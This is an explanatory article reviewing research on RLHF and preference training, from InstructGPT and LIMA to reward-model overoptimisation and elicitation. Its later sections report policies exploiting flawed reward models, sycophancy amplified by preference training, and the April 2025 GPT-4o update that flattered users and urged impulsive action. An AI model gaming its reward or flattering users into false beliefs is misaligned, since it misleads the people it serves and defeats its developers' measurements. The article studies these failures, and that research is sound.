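| French-to-English translation | 38.9 | 36.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |
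| RTE (whether a conclusion follows from a text) | 56.3 | 57.0 | 70.4 | 66.8 |

The pretraining text recovered most of the losses on SQuADv2 and translation and more than recovered the loss on HellaSwag, but it recovered little of the loss on DROP. In tests on the 1.3-billion-parameter model, even a KL penalty 100 times the usual strength did not restore the scores, and it greatly reduced the reward.

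Most of the loss on DROP had already occurred during supervised fine-tuning. But with a few worked examples in the prompt, the fine-tuned model scored 35.9 against GPT-3's 35.3, so it could still do the arithmetic. It had probably stopped giving the terse answers that the scoring requires. In translation, however, reinforcement learning without pretraining text lowered the score by about 13 points even with examples in the prompt.

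Bai and colleagues reached a more optimistic conclusion. They measured the average accuracy of models of several sizes on seven benchmarks of general knowledge, common sense and science. Feedback training lowered the scores of small models. It raised the scores of the models with 13 and 52 billion parameters when the prompt contained no examples, and left their scores about the same when the prompt contained examples. The large models improved on every benchmark except TriviaQA, a trivia quiz.

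Bai and colleagues found the same pattern in programming. They took models already fine-tuned on Python code and gave them the usual feedback training, which included almost no code. The larger models then solved more programming problems than before, while the small ones solved fewer. The researchers thought the larger models had become better at following instructions in general.

Model size explains only part of the difference between OpenAI's and Anthropic's results. OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model scored lower on HellaSwag until OpenAI added pretraining text to the training, whereas Anthropic's 52-billion-parameter model improved on the same benchmark without it. Anthropic's multiple-choice prompts listed the possible answers, which by itself helped large models and hurt small ones. Its comparisons also came mainly from conversations with 52-billion-parameter models, so its small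 models learned from feedback on answers unlike their own. Anthropic's seven benchmarks didn't include translation or questions about a passage, where OpenAI had found the largest losses.

### What the 1.3-billion-parameter result shows

The large GPT-3 scored higher than the small InstructGPT on all eight of OpenAI's benchmarks for reading, inference, sentiment and translation when neither model saw worked examples. GPT-3 scored 78% to InstructGPT's 55% on HellaSwag, 64 to 45 on SQuADv2 and 39 to 26 on translation. Labelers still preferred the small InstructGPT because it attempted the task, while GPT-3 often didn't.

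The prompts favoured this outcome. About 57% asked for a piece of writing or for ideas, and few would have exposed gaps in knowledge. OpenAI also told labelers to skip prompts that were unclear and, generally, those that needed expertise they lacked. The labelers couldn't see what customers wanted the answers for. The result is therefore good evidence of how useful the answers looked on everyday requests, but not of whether a small model can replace a large one on hard questions.

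A model trained on certain people's preferences might please only those people. To test this, OpenAI had the models judged by a second group of labelers who had produced none of the training data. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) explains that these labelers came from the same suppliers as the first group but did not take the screening test. They preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate as the first group did.

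In another check, Ouyang and colleagues divided the training labelers into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. These models predicted the remaining group's choices 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the groups they were trained on. Individual taste therefore explains little of the preference for InstructGPT. But both sets of judges were paid contractors from the same labour market, and neither check involved the customers who wrote the prompts or experts who could verify the answers.

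### Summaries as a second case

In the summarising experiment by Stiennon and colleagues, a model trained with human feedback outperformed even the largest supervised model, which was ten times its size. The supervised models had already been fine-tuned for the task on well over 100,000 Reddit posts with summaries written by the people who posted them. This makes the experiment a better test than InstructGPT of whether feedback does more than teach a model to recognise a request, since a sceptic could attribute the whole InstructGPT result to GPT-3's failure to do so.

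Length accounts for part of the advantage. Models trained on feedback wrote longer summaries, which can cover more of a post. Adjusting for length lowered their win rates against the human-written summaries by about five percentage points. It also removed about a third of the gap between the feedback-trained and supervised models with 6.7 billion parameters. Even after this adjustment, labelers preferred the larger feedback-trained model's summaries to the human-written ones about 65% of the time.

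Labelers also scored summaries for coverage, accuracy, coherence and overall quality. The feedback-trained models did better than the supervised ones on all four, with the largest gain in coverage. The 6.7-billion-parameter feedback-trained model received the top overall score of 7 for 45% of its summaries, compared with 20% for the supervised model of the same size and 23% for the human-written summaries.

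The improvement carried over to news articles, which neither the feedback nor the fine-tuning had included. At similar lengths, the model's news summaries were nearly as good as those from a T5 model fine-tuned specifically to summarize news. The human-written news summaries were a weak benchmark, because labelers preferred the first three sentences of the article to them.

### What preference training adds to current models

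Developers now apply preference training to models that already follow instructions, so the gains measured in 2022 are a poor guide to what it adds today. Some open recipes include scores after every training stage, so readers can isolate the effect of the preference stage. In the two recipes below that include an RLHF stage, a trained reward model rather than a person scores the answers during that stage.

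In *Nemotron-Cascade*, Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025) started from Qwen3 base models with 8 and 14 billion parameters. They placed RLHF directly after supervised fine-tuning and followed it with separate stages for instruction following, mathematics, programming and software engineering. The 72-billion-parameter reward model learned from 82,000 preference pairs, some based on human judgements and others that the team generated with other models. The table tracks the 8-billion-parameter model that can answer with or without lengthy reasoning.

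| Benchmark | Supervised fine-tuning | After RLHF | After instruction-following stage | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArenaHard (open-ended requests, model judge) | 70.0 | 90.1 | 88.0 | 87.9 |
| IFEval (instructions a program can check) | 70.8 | 50.1 | 90.4 | 90.2 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 (programming problems) | 56.7 | 67.2 | 66.7 | 71.1 |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 72.8 | 75.0 | 75.2 | 80.1 |
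| MMLU (general knowledge) | 83.0 | 83.1 | 83.4 | 83.7 |

RLHF raised the score on open-ended requests by 20 points and left general knowledge unchanged, much as the early experiments would suggest. More surprisingly, RLHF produced 10.5 of the 14.4 points that the whole reinforcement learning sequence added on LiveCodeBench, even though the team had removed mathematics and competitive programming prompts from this stage.

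Wang and colleagues attribute this to shorter, less repetitive reasoning, which lets the model finish more problems within its token limit. RLHF also capped responses at 12,000 tokens, and unfinished ones usually received low scores. Part of the gain may therefore come from pressure to be brief rather than from human preferences.

The 21-point fall on IFEval is a modern example of an alignment tax. A reward model trained on human preferences may score a fuller answer above one that keeps to a word limit. The next stage, which used a program to check the constraints, raised the IFEval score above its level before the fall but lowered the ArenaHard score by two points.

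*Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), by contrast, puts RLHF last. This Amazon recipe starts with GLM-4.5-Air-Base, a 106-billion-parameter model, and runs seven other stages before RLHF, including training on reasoning, code and tool use. The RLHF stage uses an existing public reward model and 75,815 prompts from the data that Anthropic released in 2022. It does not use the human choices that came with those prompts, and the project collected no new human labels.

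On Arena-Hard v2, a newer version of the same kind of test, the last stage raised the win rate against a version of GPT-4 from 83.1% to 89.1% on hard prompts and from 38.6% to 53.0% on creative writing. These gains are similar under the Bradley-Terry formula, which accounts for the hard-prompt win rate starting much closer to 100%. They are equivalent to beating the previous version of the model in about 62% and 64% of direct comparisons, respectively. The comparable figure for the reinforcement learning step in InstructGPT was 73%, although with human judges and different prompts.

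The stage barely changed scores on the mathematics and instruction-following benchmarks that the team monitored, moving them by at most 1.3 points. Earlier stages had produced much larger gains on their own targets, such as 14 points on a test of precise instructions and seven on programming. Even after this stage, the model's creative writing score was below the 60.3% of GLM-4.5-Air, the original developer's release of the same base model.

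The order of the stages probably explains much of the contrast between the two recipes. *Nemotron-Cascade* used RLHF as the first reinforcement learning stage, so RLHF's measured gains included making long-winded reasoning more efficient. *Rufus-Air* applied RLHF after other stages had already trained the model's reasoning and code. The models and reward models also differ, so this is not a controlled comparison, but we can't treat a stage's measured contribution as a fixed property of preference training.

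Chang and colleagues also found that a poor match between prompts and reward model could make preference training harmful. Training on an unfiltered version of the Anthropic prompts noticeably worsened coding and instruction following. A more varied set of prompts was too difficult for the reward model to score reliably, and scientific reasoning got worse while the reward slowly rose.

Direct preference optimisation gives further evidence because developers can compare it with ordinary fine-tuning on the same answers. In *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on a family of open models, further fine-tuning on the preferred answers alone lowered scores on every evaluation task. Training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers raised performance, so the contrast between them must have added useful information. The 7-billion-parameter model also did better after 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning on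 checkable tasks if it had preference training first, although the version without it nearly caught up on competition mathematics.

*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) describes how, for half of those pairs, a 32-billion-parameter model wrote the preferred answer and a 0.6-billion-parameter model wrote the rejected one. None of the pairs came from people comparing answers. The same training stage more than doubled how often the 7-billion-parameter model sycophantically agreed with users, and later reinforcement learning did not undo the change.

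## Why a small amount of feedback had a large effect

GPT-3 learned from about 300 billion tokens of text, while InstructGPT's labelers worked on only tens of thousands of prompts. The leading explanation for why so little feedback had such a large effect is elicitation. On this account, the base model already has the knowledge and skills to answer well, because its training text contained many good answers among everything else. Feedback changes which kind of continuation the model usually produces.

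A rough calculation makes this plausible. Suppose a base model gives a direct, helpful answer once in 1,000 samples. Selecting that behaviour takes about ten bits of information, and a comparison provides at most one. Training needs far more than ten comparisons, because labelers disagree and a comparison doesn't show why one response was preferred. But the same change in behaviour helps on almost every prompt, whereas a fact learned from one comparison helps only on questions about that fact. If feedback works by eliciting behaviour the base model can already produce, we should expect a one-off jump, because once the model reliably answers requests, further feedback of the same kind has much less left to change.

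### A thousand examples

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) tested how few examples this selection requires. They fine-tuned Meta's 65-billion-parameter LLaMA base model on 1,000 prompts and answers, without comparisons or reinforcement learning. Of these examples, 750 came from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and a Reddit forum for fiction. The researchers wrote another 200 and took 50 from a collection of language tasks. They kept the prompts varied and the style of the answers uniform.

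Crowdworkers then compared LIMA with other assistants on 300 prompts. They judged LIMA's answer equal to or better than GPT-4's 43% of the time. The figure was 58% against Google's Bard and 65% against DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF. Zhou and colleagues saw the results as support for the "superficial alignment hypothesis", which holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that later training teaches it which formats to use when responding to users.

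LIMA was first trained without any conversations of more than one turn, and it failed on 15 of 42 turns in ten test conversations. Adding 30 example dialogues to its training data reduced the failures to 1 of 46 turns and raised the share of excellent replies from 45% to 76%. Thirty dialogues are too few to teach a model how conversation works in general.

In tests on a 7-billion-parameter model, increasing the number of Stack Exchange examples up to 16-fold left quality flat, according to a model judge. Filtering the examples for quality and style raised the score by half a point on a six-point scale.

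LIMA is weaker evidence about RLHF than the comparison with DaVinci003 suggests, because the two assistants had different base models. The 1,000 examples also reflected more human judgement than their number suggests. For the Stack Exchange examples, the researchers chose highly rated questions and used the top answer only if it had a score of at least 10. LIMA was also less robust than commercial assistants. It responded safely to 24 of 30 sensitive prompts, but to only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent.

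### Which words change

In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) examined how training affects individual tokens. They had Llama-2-7b-chat, which Meta trained with RLHF, answer 1,000 requests. At each position, they gave the base model the request and the answer so far, then checked how highly it ranked the token the chat model chose next.

The chat model's token was the base model's most likely token 77.7% of the time and among its three most likely 92.2% of the time. The differences were concentrated near the start of answers, and were mostly in words such as "Thank", "However" and "Here" and in the wording of refusals and safety warnings. The base model would usually have produced the same words for factual content.

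The researchers then tried to get the same behaviour without training, by giving base models a fixed prompt with general instructions and three example answers written in an assistant's style. On their own test set, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model with this prompt matched or beat Meta's chat version. This is a stronger result than OpenAI's, where prompting GPT-3 closed only about half of the gap to InstructGPT.

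Changing a small share of tokens can still change the answer a lot. In the token test, the base model always continued text that the chat model had started. If the chat model opens with "I'm sorry", the base model can easily predict the rest of the refusal, even though it would rarely have started one itself.

Lambert agrees that post-training (everything after the bulk of pretraining) elicits abilities the model already has, but he rejects the word "superficial". In Interconnects' *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*, he compares post-training to a Formula 1 season, in which teams start with a new chassis and engine, then gain a great deal from a year of work on aerodynamics and other systems. His own group raised the average evaluation score of its OLMoE Instruct model from 35 to 48 while leaving most of the pretraining unchanged.

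Lambert argues that a few thousand examples can improve chat benchmarks without improving harder skills. The main counterargument to elicitation is that post-training teaches specific skills, and models kept improving as one mathematics dataset grew to 14.3 million examples. Lambert replies that most of that gain came early, and that reinforcement learning on a few thousand problems can achieve more. He accepts that post-training can teach new skills, but says it is hard to know whether a skill is entirely new to the model.

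### New ability or more reliable answers

Reinforcement learning on checkable problems is a harder test of elicitation, because a change of style alone shouldn't make a wrong answer right. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, trained Qwen3-4B-Base on mathematics problems, which raised its accuracy on 120 competition problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. They then had the base model write the answers, but inserted the trained model's most likely token wherever it differed from the base model's.

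Replacing about 4% of the tokens raised accuracy to 18.4%, achieving 90.5% of the full gain. The replacements also nearly doubled the length of the answers, so a few changed tokens affected the rest of the text. Forcing the base model to begin with "Alright", the trained model's usual opening, alone produced 35% of the gain.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether reinforcement learning does more than raise the probability of answers the base model was already most likely to give. They compared it with power sampling, a method that favours those answers. On an easier mathematics test, power sampling added 2 to 4 points, while reinforcement learning added about 13. On the competition problems, power sampling gave no consistent gain. It also produced more repetition and more unfinished answers, which may explain part of its failure. Still, the results suggest that reinforcement learning selects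 useful choices that are plausible under the base model but not the most likely. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) also found that training mostly reorders tokens that were already plausible, though it suggests that the rare cases where training promotes an unlikely token may matter.

Researchers usually study this question with pass@*k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. If training only makes existing solutions more likely, the base model should catch up when both models get many attempts. *What Broke & Why* found that reinforcement learning made Qwen3-14B more reliable but led it to explore fewer approaches. Pass@1 rose by 2.1 points, while pass@64 fell from 66.7% to 63.3%.

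*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school mathematics problems that a small model got wrong before training and right afterwards. The untrained model solved each problem within 64 attempts, and on average 23.5% of its attempts succeeded.

The most detailed breakdown comes from Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, which compared 20 publicly released models with the models they started from. All the starting models could already reason at length. Yang split each change in accuracy into three parts:

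- **Finishing:** giving an answer before the token limit.
- **Reliability:** being right more often among finished answers.
- **Reach:** solving problems that the starting model finished eight times and got wrong every time, minus the reverse cases.

At tight token limits, finishing accounted for 82% of the change. With more tokens, the starting models closed most of that gap without training. When they already had enough tokens to finish, training mainly improved reliability. Reach added at most 2.1 points on each of the four test sets. Yang checked 144 physics problems that only the trained models had solved, and just 3.5% of these successes held up when he sampled more answers or read the reasoning.

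*KARL* (2026) presents contrary evidence from agents that search for information. After three rounds of reinforcement learning, the trained agent's best score in two attempts exceeded the base model's best in sixteen. *KARL* treats this as a sign of new problem-solving ability, but greater reliability could produce the same pattern. If a base model solves a problem 5% of the time, it has a 56% chance of succeeding at least once in sixteen attempts. If training raises its success rate to 40%, it has a 64% chance in two. *KARL* also reports solutions to previously unsolved prompts, which is better evidence, although a limited number of failures can't prove that a problem was out of reach.

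Some evidence suggests that longer or better-designed training achieves more. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* found that short training mostly improved formatting, while sustained training added a modest gain in reasoning. Yang cites 2025 work by Liu and colleagues in which prolonged training expanded the set of problems a model could solve. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that a curriculum (a planned sequence of training problems) can overcome the lack of training signal from problems the model never solves.

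Part of the disagreement is about what counts as an existing ability. A language model gives almost any text some tiny probability, so in principle it could produce almost any proof. A model that solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts needs about 6,900 attempts for an even chance of success. Raising that rate to 50% would be elicitation in the strict sense, but a user would reasonably call it a new ability. The evidence for elicitation is good for short training runs on small open models, but much weaker for the leading developers' longer runs.

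### Did RLHF make ChatGPT successful?

Paul Christiano, first author on the 2017 experiments with simulated robots, defended his work on RLHF in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). Critics had argued that this work made AI systems more profitable and so hastened dangerous capabilities. Christiano replied that RLHF was not very important commercially at that point. He thought that imitation learning, which trains a model on good example answers, worked nearly as well, and that cruder fixes could deal with many obvious problems.

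Oliver, a commenter whom Christiano mentions in a later footnote, found this baffling so soon after ChatGPT's success. He considered RLHF the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3 and credited it with most of ChatGPT's success. He estimated that ChatGPT had the same effect as about $10 billion of investment in AI.

Christiano answered that the underlying model had also improved a great deal since GPT-3. He attributed ChatGPT's impact mainly to its design as a conversational assistant, its ease of access, and the public's failure to notice earlier progress. He thought training on good example dialogues would have had a very similar effect. As evidence, he cited two OpenAI models, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003. He described the first as supervised and the second as trained with RLHF, and said comparisons had shown real but modest differences.

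Comparing those two models is inconclusive. Another commenter explained that OpenAI had trained text-davinci-002 on the model answers that human reviewers rated highest. Both models had therefore learned from human judgements of model output, but their training used those judgements differently. Other commenters noted that OpenAI might also have changed the pretraining data.

Oliver later pointed to Sydney, Microsoft's erratic Bing chatbot, as an example of what happens without RLHF. The example relied on a guess about how Microsoft had trained Sydney, and another commenter thought the cause was poor supervised training. One participant more usefully suggested that RLHF might add little to a model's good answers but do more to prevent bad ones.

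OpenAI's InstructGPT experiments are a better test because they used the same family of base models throughout. Reinforcement learning won 73% of comparisons against demonstrations alone, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that imitation does "nearly as well". Its larger effect on truthfulness also fits the suggestion about bad answers. Christiano could fairly reply that imitation can do better than it did with OpenAI's demonstrations, and LIMA gives him some support.

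Oliver's claim goes further beyond the evidence. Prompting and demonstrations had already made GPT-3 much more useful before any reinforcement learning, and ChatGPT had a stronger base model and a free chat interface. We can't tell from the InstructGPT results how much of a product's popularity came from RLHF. The two men ended up closer on the dollar figures. Christiano said he would probably accept $10 billion as a 2% to 5% increase, once he saw that Oliver was counting $200 billion to $500 billion of total AI investment.

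### Compute-equivalent gain

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a common scale for comparing such techniques. The compute-equivalent gain is the factor by which training compute would have to grow to produce the same improvement. The calculation has four steps:

1. Measure the score of a model trained with compute *C*, without the technique.
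2. Measure the same model's score with the technique.
3. Estimate the compute *C*′ that a model without the technique would need to reach the second score.
4. Divide *C*′ by *C*.

Suppose a model scores 40% on a test, and each doubling of training compute adds four points. A technique that raises the score to 52% has the same effect as three doublings, so its compute-equivalent gain is 8. If each doubling added only one point, the same technique would match twelve doublings, a gain of 4,096. A huge figure may mean only that extra pretraining does little to raise that score.

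Davidson and colleagues used published results rather than running their own experiments. They mostly looked for cases where a small model with a technique beat a larger model without it, which gives a minimum estimate of the gain. Most techniques were worth more than a 5-fold increase in training compute, and some more than a 20-fold increase. They usually required a one-time use of less than 1% of the compute used for pretraining. Epoch AI's summary under the same title shortens the gain to "5 to 20x", although its text gives a typical range of 5 to 30.

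The table puts feedback and several ways of combining attempts on this scale. The last column shows how much more computation each answer takes.

| Technique | Test | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of pretraining | Cost per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT's training | Labelers' preferences | over 3,900 | 0.31% | unchanged |
| InstructGPT's training | TruthfulQA and two summarising tests | over 130 | 0.31% | unchanged |
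| A trained verifier picks the best of 100 solutions | School mathematics | over 26 | about 0.05% | 200 times |
| AlphaCode's training and selection methods | Competitive programming | about 6 | about 0.45% | under 2 times |
| LATS, an agent that searches over possible solutions | HumanEval programming problems | over 10 | none | about 80 times |

The figure of 3,900 is not very reliable. Davidson and colleagues call the measure "overly optimistic" because reinforcement learning had directly optimised for labelers' preferences. They got 3,900 by multiplying a gain of 30 from demonstrations by a gain of 130 from reinforcement learning, but in their footnote they multiplied 4 by 130 to get 520. Plain GPT-3 was also a weak baseline. InstructGPT's training brought little or no gain on many standard language benchmarks.

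The AlphaCode figure is weak evidence about the effect of selection because it reflects several techniques combined, most of which changed how Google DeepMind fine-tuned the model. The selection step groups programs by their behaviour and submits one from each large group. With 1,000 candidate programs per problem, adding this step changed the larger model's solve rate from 12.4% to 12.2%.

LATS is a form of scaffolding, a program that organises repeated calls to a model. GPT-3.5 with LATS beat GPT-4 with an ordinary prompt on HumanEval. OpenAI hasn't disclosed either model's training compute, so the gain of 10 depends on outside estimates. Davidson and colleagues calculated a gain of about 400 for LATS on a question-answering test, but from only two data points.

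The scale also doesn't show that feedback training uses compute once, while a verifier or search agent uses extra compute for every answer. This difference matters most for combining models. In the mathematics experiment, the 6-billion-parameter model with a verifier beat a 175-billion-parameter model. Per answer, the larger model uses about 29 times as much compute as the small model alone, and the verifier method uses 200 times as much. The combination saved training compute but used about seven times as much compute per question as the larger model, so it would fail a comparison at equal compute per answer.

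These estimates are dated. They rely mainly on GPT-3, Google's PaLM and other models from 2020 to 2023, some of which had too little training data for their size. That made larger models look worse than they should have, which inflated some of the gains. Davidson and colleagues found smaller gains from step-by-step reasoning when they used data from more recent models. Developers now train models to follow instructions and reason at length, so a new technique has to improve on a much stronger starting point.

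In a follow-up for the risk-assessment organisation SaferAI, Eli and Joel estimated how quickly such techniques improve over time. Their figures were very rough, and they concluded that the existing data were insufficient. They called for experiments on how well different techniques combine, because multiplying the separate gains assumes that the gains don't overlap.

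## When training for approval lowers quality

A reward model only approximates human judgement, so reinforcement learning finds answers that the reward model overrates as well as answers that people would like. If training raises the reward score far enough, true quality stalls or falls. Researchers call this overoptimisation. It is a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

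More comparisons can make the reward model match labelers' choices more closely, but that doesn't improve quality when labelers prefer an answer that is flattering or only looks right.

### The rise and fall of true quality

Measuring overoptimisation with human judges would take a huge number of labels, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a model instead. They treated InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the "gold" standard and had it label 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these pairs. They then optimised a policy against each proxy and scored the policy's answers with the gold model.

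They optimised with best-of-*n* sampling, which draws *n* answers from the unchanged policy and returns the one with the highest proxy score, and with reinforcement learning, which changes the policy. In both cases they measured how far the answers had moved from the original policy by *d*, the square root of the KL divergence. For best-of-*n*, the KL divergence is ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, which is 1.4 for ten answers and 5.9 for 1,000.

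The gain in gold score followed two simple formulas, where *a* and *b* are constants fitted to each proxy:

best-of-*n*: gain = *d*(*a* − *b* · *d*)

reinforcement learning: gain = *d*(*a* − *b* · ln *d*)

Both curves rise, peak and then fall. The best-of-*n* curve peaks at *d* = *a*/(2*b*). The reinforcement learning curve has slope *a* − *b* · ln *d* − *b*, so it peaks at *d* = e^(*a*/*b* − 1). With invented values of *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.4, the reinforcement learning curve peaks at *d* = e^1.5, or about 4.5, which corresponds to a KL divergence of about 20.

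| KL divergence | 5 | 20 | 60 | 148 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *d* | 2.2 | 4.5 | 7.7 | 12.2 |
| Gain in gold score | 1.5 | 1.8 | 1.4 | 0 |

The policy achieves 85% of its possible gain in the first quarter of the KL distance to the peak. At a KL of 148, it is no better than when it started, although its proxy score has kept rising.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula from results with up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger proxies allowed higher peaks. A larger policy gained less from training, but it peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

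One of their prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among ten answers, the proxy scored "A sponge" highest, at 0.23. Among 100, the top answer was a description of a tornado, at 0.90, and among 30,000 it was a definition of a pothole, at 0.95. The gold model gave the sponge 0.48 and the tornado −0.34, but it scored the pothole above the sponge, at 0.55, so it was wrong about this riddle too. The experiment measures the gap between a proxy and its source of labels, but not any gap between those labels and what people want.

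Gao and colleagues think the fall comes mainly from answers unlike those the proxy learned from. If longer answers were always better in the training pairs, for example, the proxy may keep rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping. Random errors in the proxy can't explain the fall. If these errors are normally distributed and vary as much as true quality does, true quality still rises by half a point for every point gained on the proxy.

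The same pattern appears outside this artificial setting. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score and found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits DPO-style methods, which have no separate reward model.

*Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Shen, Liu and colleagues at ByteDance, 2025) reports a run whose test scores peaked at around 3,500 steps and then declined. Adding 5 million new prompts to the original 1 million had brought no improvement. The reward model rated the policy's answers above a strong reference answer on about 90% of the new prompts. When the researchers read the answers, they found that many of the high-scoring ones were worse than the reference, and that the highest-scoring ones exploited the reward model most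 severely.

### KL limits and fresh comparisons

The KL penalty is the standard defence, but Gao and colleagues found that it acted only like early stopping. At a given KL divergence, the gold score was the same with or without the penalty. They warned that this result might depend on their training settings. A limit on KL divergence therefore helps only if the developer knows roughly where the true score peaks, and the developer doesn't have that score. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) argues that the limit should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

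Developers can also collect comparisons on the policy's latest answers and train a new reward model. If they split the distance *d* into *k* equal rounds with a new reward model each time, Gao and colleagues' formula becomes

gain = *d*(*a* − *b* · ln *d* + *b* · ln *k*).

In the example above, two rounds would raise the gain at *d* = 4.5 from 1.8 to 3.0, because each round starts on the steep part of the curve. This assumes that *a* and *b* stay the same across rounds, which Gao and colleagues did not test. They expect the formula to fail for very short rounds.

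Anthropic's early experiments with repeated rounds provide more direct support. Shen and colleagues also regard repeated rounds as a way to reduce exploitation of the reward model, but they found that some exploitation always remained and that the policy's answers became less varied. Combining several reward models can also reduce overoptimisation, according to work that Aouad and colleagues review.

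### Longer answers

Length is the easiest of these distortions to measure. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models on three sets of preferences. On WebGPT, a set of questions with human judgements, reinforcement learning lengthened the average answer from 100 to 230 tokens. When they compared only answers of similar length, 2% of the gain in reward remained. On the other two sets, the share was 27% for conversations and 53% for technical questions.

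Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a reward only for approaching a longer target length. The resulting models beat the fine-tuned starting model 56%, 64% and 59% of the time on the three datasets, compared with 58%, 63% and 58% for ordinary RLHF. The judges were OpenAI models, which may favour longer answers. But the longest of eight answers from the starting model won only 48% of comparisons on WebGPT, although these answers were longer than those from length training. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty discouraged repetitive padding, so the model had to add detail to reach the target.

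None of their remedies worked in every setting. Tripling the KL penalty shortened WebGPT answers to 120 tokens, but the resulting model won only 45% of comparisons with ordinary RLHF. Balancing the comparisons so that longer answers had no advantage cut the WebGPT reward model's accuracy from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing, which suggests that the reward model had learned little from that dataset besides length.

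These were small models with weak reward models, and the result doesn't extend to all of RLHF. The summaries in Stiennon and colleagues' experiment kept most of their advantage after an adjustment for length. In the DPO experiments, correcting for length didn't remove the rise and fall caused by overoptimisation, and may have made it worse.

### Agreeing with the user

Sycophancy is the tendency to endorse a user's belief even when it is false. It often increases during preference training. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) worked out when this should happen. Their proof starts from the exact solution for the best policy, which multiplies each answer's probability by e^(*r*/β), where *r* is the answer's score and β is the weight of the KL penalty. Agreement with a false belief becomes more common exactly when this factor is larger, on average, for agreeing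 answers than for correcting ones.

Suppose a model agrees with a false claim 30% of the time, and every agreeing answer scores one point more than every correcting answer. With β at 0.5, the best policy agrees 76% of the time. If the model had agreed only 1% of the time before training, the figure would rise to 7%. Training therefore increases agreement with false claims most on questions where the original model often gives either answer.

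Shapira and colleagues then traced the difference in scores to the labelers. If the labelers' choices fit the Bradley-Terry formula, agreeing answers score higher on average than corrective ones when the average log-odds of labelers choosing agreement over correction is positive. This bias produces a sycophantic reward even with unlimited data and a perfectly trained reward model. The average log-odds can be negative even if labelers favour agreement in most pairs. For example, if they choose the agreeing answer 55% of the time in nine pairs but only 5% of the time in a tenth, the reward favours correction.

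To see how common the problem is, the researchers added a user's mistaken belief to factual questions. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the belief and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. As *n* grew, best-of-*n* sampling made a model more sycophantic on those prompts and less sycophantic on the rest.

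This is good evidence that a biased reward drives the behaviour, and that the bias is far from universal. It is less direct evidence about people, because the experiment tested reward models and used answers written under instructions to agree with the user or correct them. Shapira and colleagues cite earlier work in which people were more likely to prefer answers that matched a user's views, even after accounting for truthfulness. But human comparisons aren't the only possible cause, because Olmo 3 also became more sycophantic after training on pairs that no person had compared.

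Checking whether labelers agree may not reveal such a bias. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out that labelers who share working conditions may also share the biases those conditions produce.

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a false belief. In the example above, a penalty of one point would return agreement to 30%. Papadatos and Freedman had earlier found that a similar penalty reduced sycophancy in best-of-*n* sampling. But the method needs a reliable detector of agreement, and a policy may also learn to exploit the detector's errors. Nobody has yet shown how much helpfulness the smallest sufficient penalty would preserve.

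They also suspect that sycophancy gets worse when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answer, because that person may share the mistake. They did not test this, but ordinary chatbot users rate answers to their own prompts.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, over April 24 and 25, 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's first statement on the problem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

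The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It called this an early assessment and did not publish the weights of the signals or a test without the thumbs ratings. User feedback is therefore a likely contributor, but OpenAI's account doesn't show how much of the increase in sycophancy it caused.

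The new version did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and users in a small trial appeared to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy, and OpenAI's release checks did not test for it. OpenAI chose to trust the favourable results. The user trial was poorly suited to catching sycophancy because it measured approval, which was also part of the training reward.

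By Sunday, April 27, the problem was clear, and OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It promised to add sycophancy tests and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when user trials look good.

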